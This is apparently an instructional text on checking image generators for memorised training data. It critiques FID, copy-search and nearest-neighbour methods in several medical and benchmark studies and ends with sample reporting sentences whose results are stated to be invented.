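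*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 medical imaging studies published between 2020 and September 2025. Of these, 101 used automated measures of image quality, most often just one, chiefly FID, and 47 did not assess image quality at all. The review puts measures of privacy and memorisation in their own category, recommends combining them with measures of fidelity, diversity and usefulness, and calls for a consensus reporting guideline. It included only studies that trained a diagnostic model on the synthetic images, so its counts may not hold for medical image generation in general.

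The review found that authors rarely released their code, random seeds, synthetic images or trained models, so readers often could not repeat a check themselves.

### A reference score and 50 images

*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* describes four diffusion models trained on 85,716 images of five-day-old embryos. It measures FID against 1,000 held-out test images and also reports the FID between two sets of real embryo images, which is 14.71. The four models' best FIDs were between 21.7 and 23.6. An FID of 22 would be poor on CIFAR-10, but here it is about 7 points above the FID between real images. The study also warns that some earlier embryo generators may have low FIDs because they were compared with their own training images.

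The reference of 14.71 is a single value with no spread, computed from about 1,000 images per set, so much of it may be noise. If the two real sets came from different years or had a different mix of embryo grades, it includes those differences too. There is no FID against training images, so the gap is unknown.

The study used SSCD to search for copies among only 50 images per setting, too few to rule out a copy rate below about 6%. It had already generated 1,000 images per setting for FID, and searching all of those would have lowered this limit to 0.3%.

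Embryos look alike, so the study used an SSCD cut-off of 0.85 instead of the usual 0.6 or so. It chose this value by altering real images and comparing generated images with their closest matches. Adapting the cut-off to the data was sensible, but a study should not use generated images to set the cut-off it then applies to them. Running the 1,000 test images through the same search would have shown how often a new embryo exceeds 0.85.

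The study also found that adding generated images to 4,000 real ones made a classifier of embryo grades more accurate. Unlike in the naive augmentation score, copies could have helped here, because the generator had learned from over 20 times as many images as the classifier. A model that only copied could have supplied real images that the classifier lacked. Some of the classifier's validation images may also have been among the copies, since they came from the same clinic and year as the generator's training images.

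### The 100 closest pairs

In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), Barr, Karmur and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 4,963 neck X-rays and released 20,063 generated ones. They searched all the generated images for near-duplicates and published the 100 most similar pairs. Two of the researchers inspected these pairs against criteria written in advance, such as near-identical outlines of the vertebrae, and found no copies.

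This is much stronger than a check of 50 images, and other researchers can inspect the same pairs. If the ranking put every copy among the top 100, the share of copies in the released set would be below about 0.015%. Barr and colleagues did not test that assumption on known copies. They used features from a general vision transformer, which may rank two different necks in the same position above a slightly altered copy. They also turned the generated spines to face left, so a copy of a right-facing X-ray might match only the mirror image of its original.

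Barr and colleagues' training curves are a reason to check more closely for copying. In a trial run with 15% of the images held out, the training and validation losses separated after 60,000 to 80,000 steps. The final model trained on all the images for up to 160,000 steps, and the released set includes samples from the last checkpoint. FID kept falling throughout, which they interpret as improving quality. But they computed it against the training images, so copying could also have lowered it.

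Eight specialists picked out the real X-ray in 29% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This is good evidence of realism, but X-rays copied from the training data would also have fooled them.

The final model has no held-out images, so the search can't have a control and a relabelling test isn't possible. Both were possible for the trial run, because its 744 validation images were chosen at random. If the trial model copied a training image 1% of the time, about nine of 5,000 samples would match one of 744 training images chosen for the test, which would be enough for a low p-value. Barr and colleagues accept that their search "cannot guarantee the absence of memorization".

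### Distances to training and test images

Researchers trained a flow-matching model, a relative of diffusion models, on MNIST. They measured nearest-neighbour distances in Inception features between 10,000 generated digits, 10,000 test digits and 10,000 of the 60,000 training digits. They compared the distances using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the shares of two groups that fall below the cut-off. The KS statistic between the generated digits' distances to the training set and their distances to the test set was 0.024. For two sets of real digits, it was 0.008.

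Using sets of equal size was correct, and many papers don't do it. However, the test is less sensitive than it appears, because a copied digit has its original in the training sample only one time in six. If a share *r* of the generated digits were copies, the KS statistic would be about *r*/6, so a value of 0.024 is compatible with about 14% copies. Comparing the generated digits with all 60,000 training digits would find every original, though the test digits would then need a correction for set size.

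The difference is also larger than chance would usually produce. With 10,000 digits in each group, chance alone would give a statistic above 0.019 only 5% of the time. She and colleagues also ran the comparison from real digits to generated ones and got 0.0238. In pixel space the statistic was about 0.085, and in a smaller version of the model the samples were 5% closer to training digits than to test digits. She and colleagues attribute the pixel result to different people having written the training and test digits. That is plausible, and repeating the measurement with randomly withheld training digits would test it.

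They state that the Inception comparison could miss rare copies, and report a separate scan that found no pixel-level duplicates at a threshold of 0.001. If that threshold is a share of the 784 pixels in a digit, it allows less than one pixel of difference, so the scan could find only exact duplicates.

On the small version of ImageNet, the average distance to training images was 1.001 times the distance to validation images. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but rare copies barely change an average. Even with 50,000 training images in the comparison, copying 1% of the time would lower the average by only 0.04%, which is less than the variation of about 0.15% from one set of training images to another.

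She and colleagues run their weakest check on the dataset where copying is most likely, about 28,000 celebrity faces. They show several samples, each beside its five nearest training images in Inception features. Their sampler starts each face from one of 10,000 clusters fitted to the training set, an average of fewer than three photographs per cluster, so a full search was most necessary for this model.

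### Sentences for stating a result

None of these checks is enough to support the statement "the model does not memorise its training data". A better statement gives the number of samples, the method and the remaining uncertainty. The examples below use invented results for a generator trained on 50,000 small photographs.

For the score and its reference:

> The generator's FID is 6.8 against 10,000 held-out images and 6.7 against 10,000 training images. The FID between two sets of 10,000 real images is 4.9. The 0.1 gap between the generator's two scores is within sampling noise, and complete copying would produce a gap of only about 1, so these scores do not rule out occasional copies.

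For a search that found nothing:

> A search of 50,000 samples against all training images and their mirror images found no copies. The same search found 940 of 1,000 altered training images. At guidance level 1.5, the share of samples that are copies of the kinds tested is therefore below about 0.006% (95% confidence). This share may differ at other guidance levels.

For a search that found some copies:

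> Of 50,000 samples, 20 were copies of 14 different training images, a rate of 0.04% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.06%). Nine of the 14 images occur more than once in the training set. The supplement shows all 20 copies with the training images they match.

For a small private dataset with no held-out images:

> The generator trained on every available scan, so there are no held-out scans to show how similar a new patient's scan would be to the training set. Two radiologists inspected the 100 closest pairs of generated and training scans and found no copies. This does not establish that the generated images are anonymous, and access to them will require a data-use agreement.
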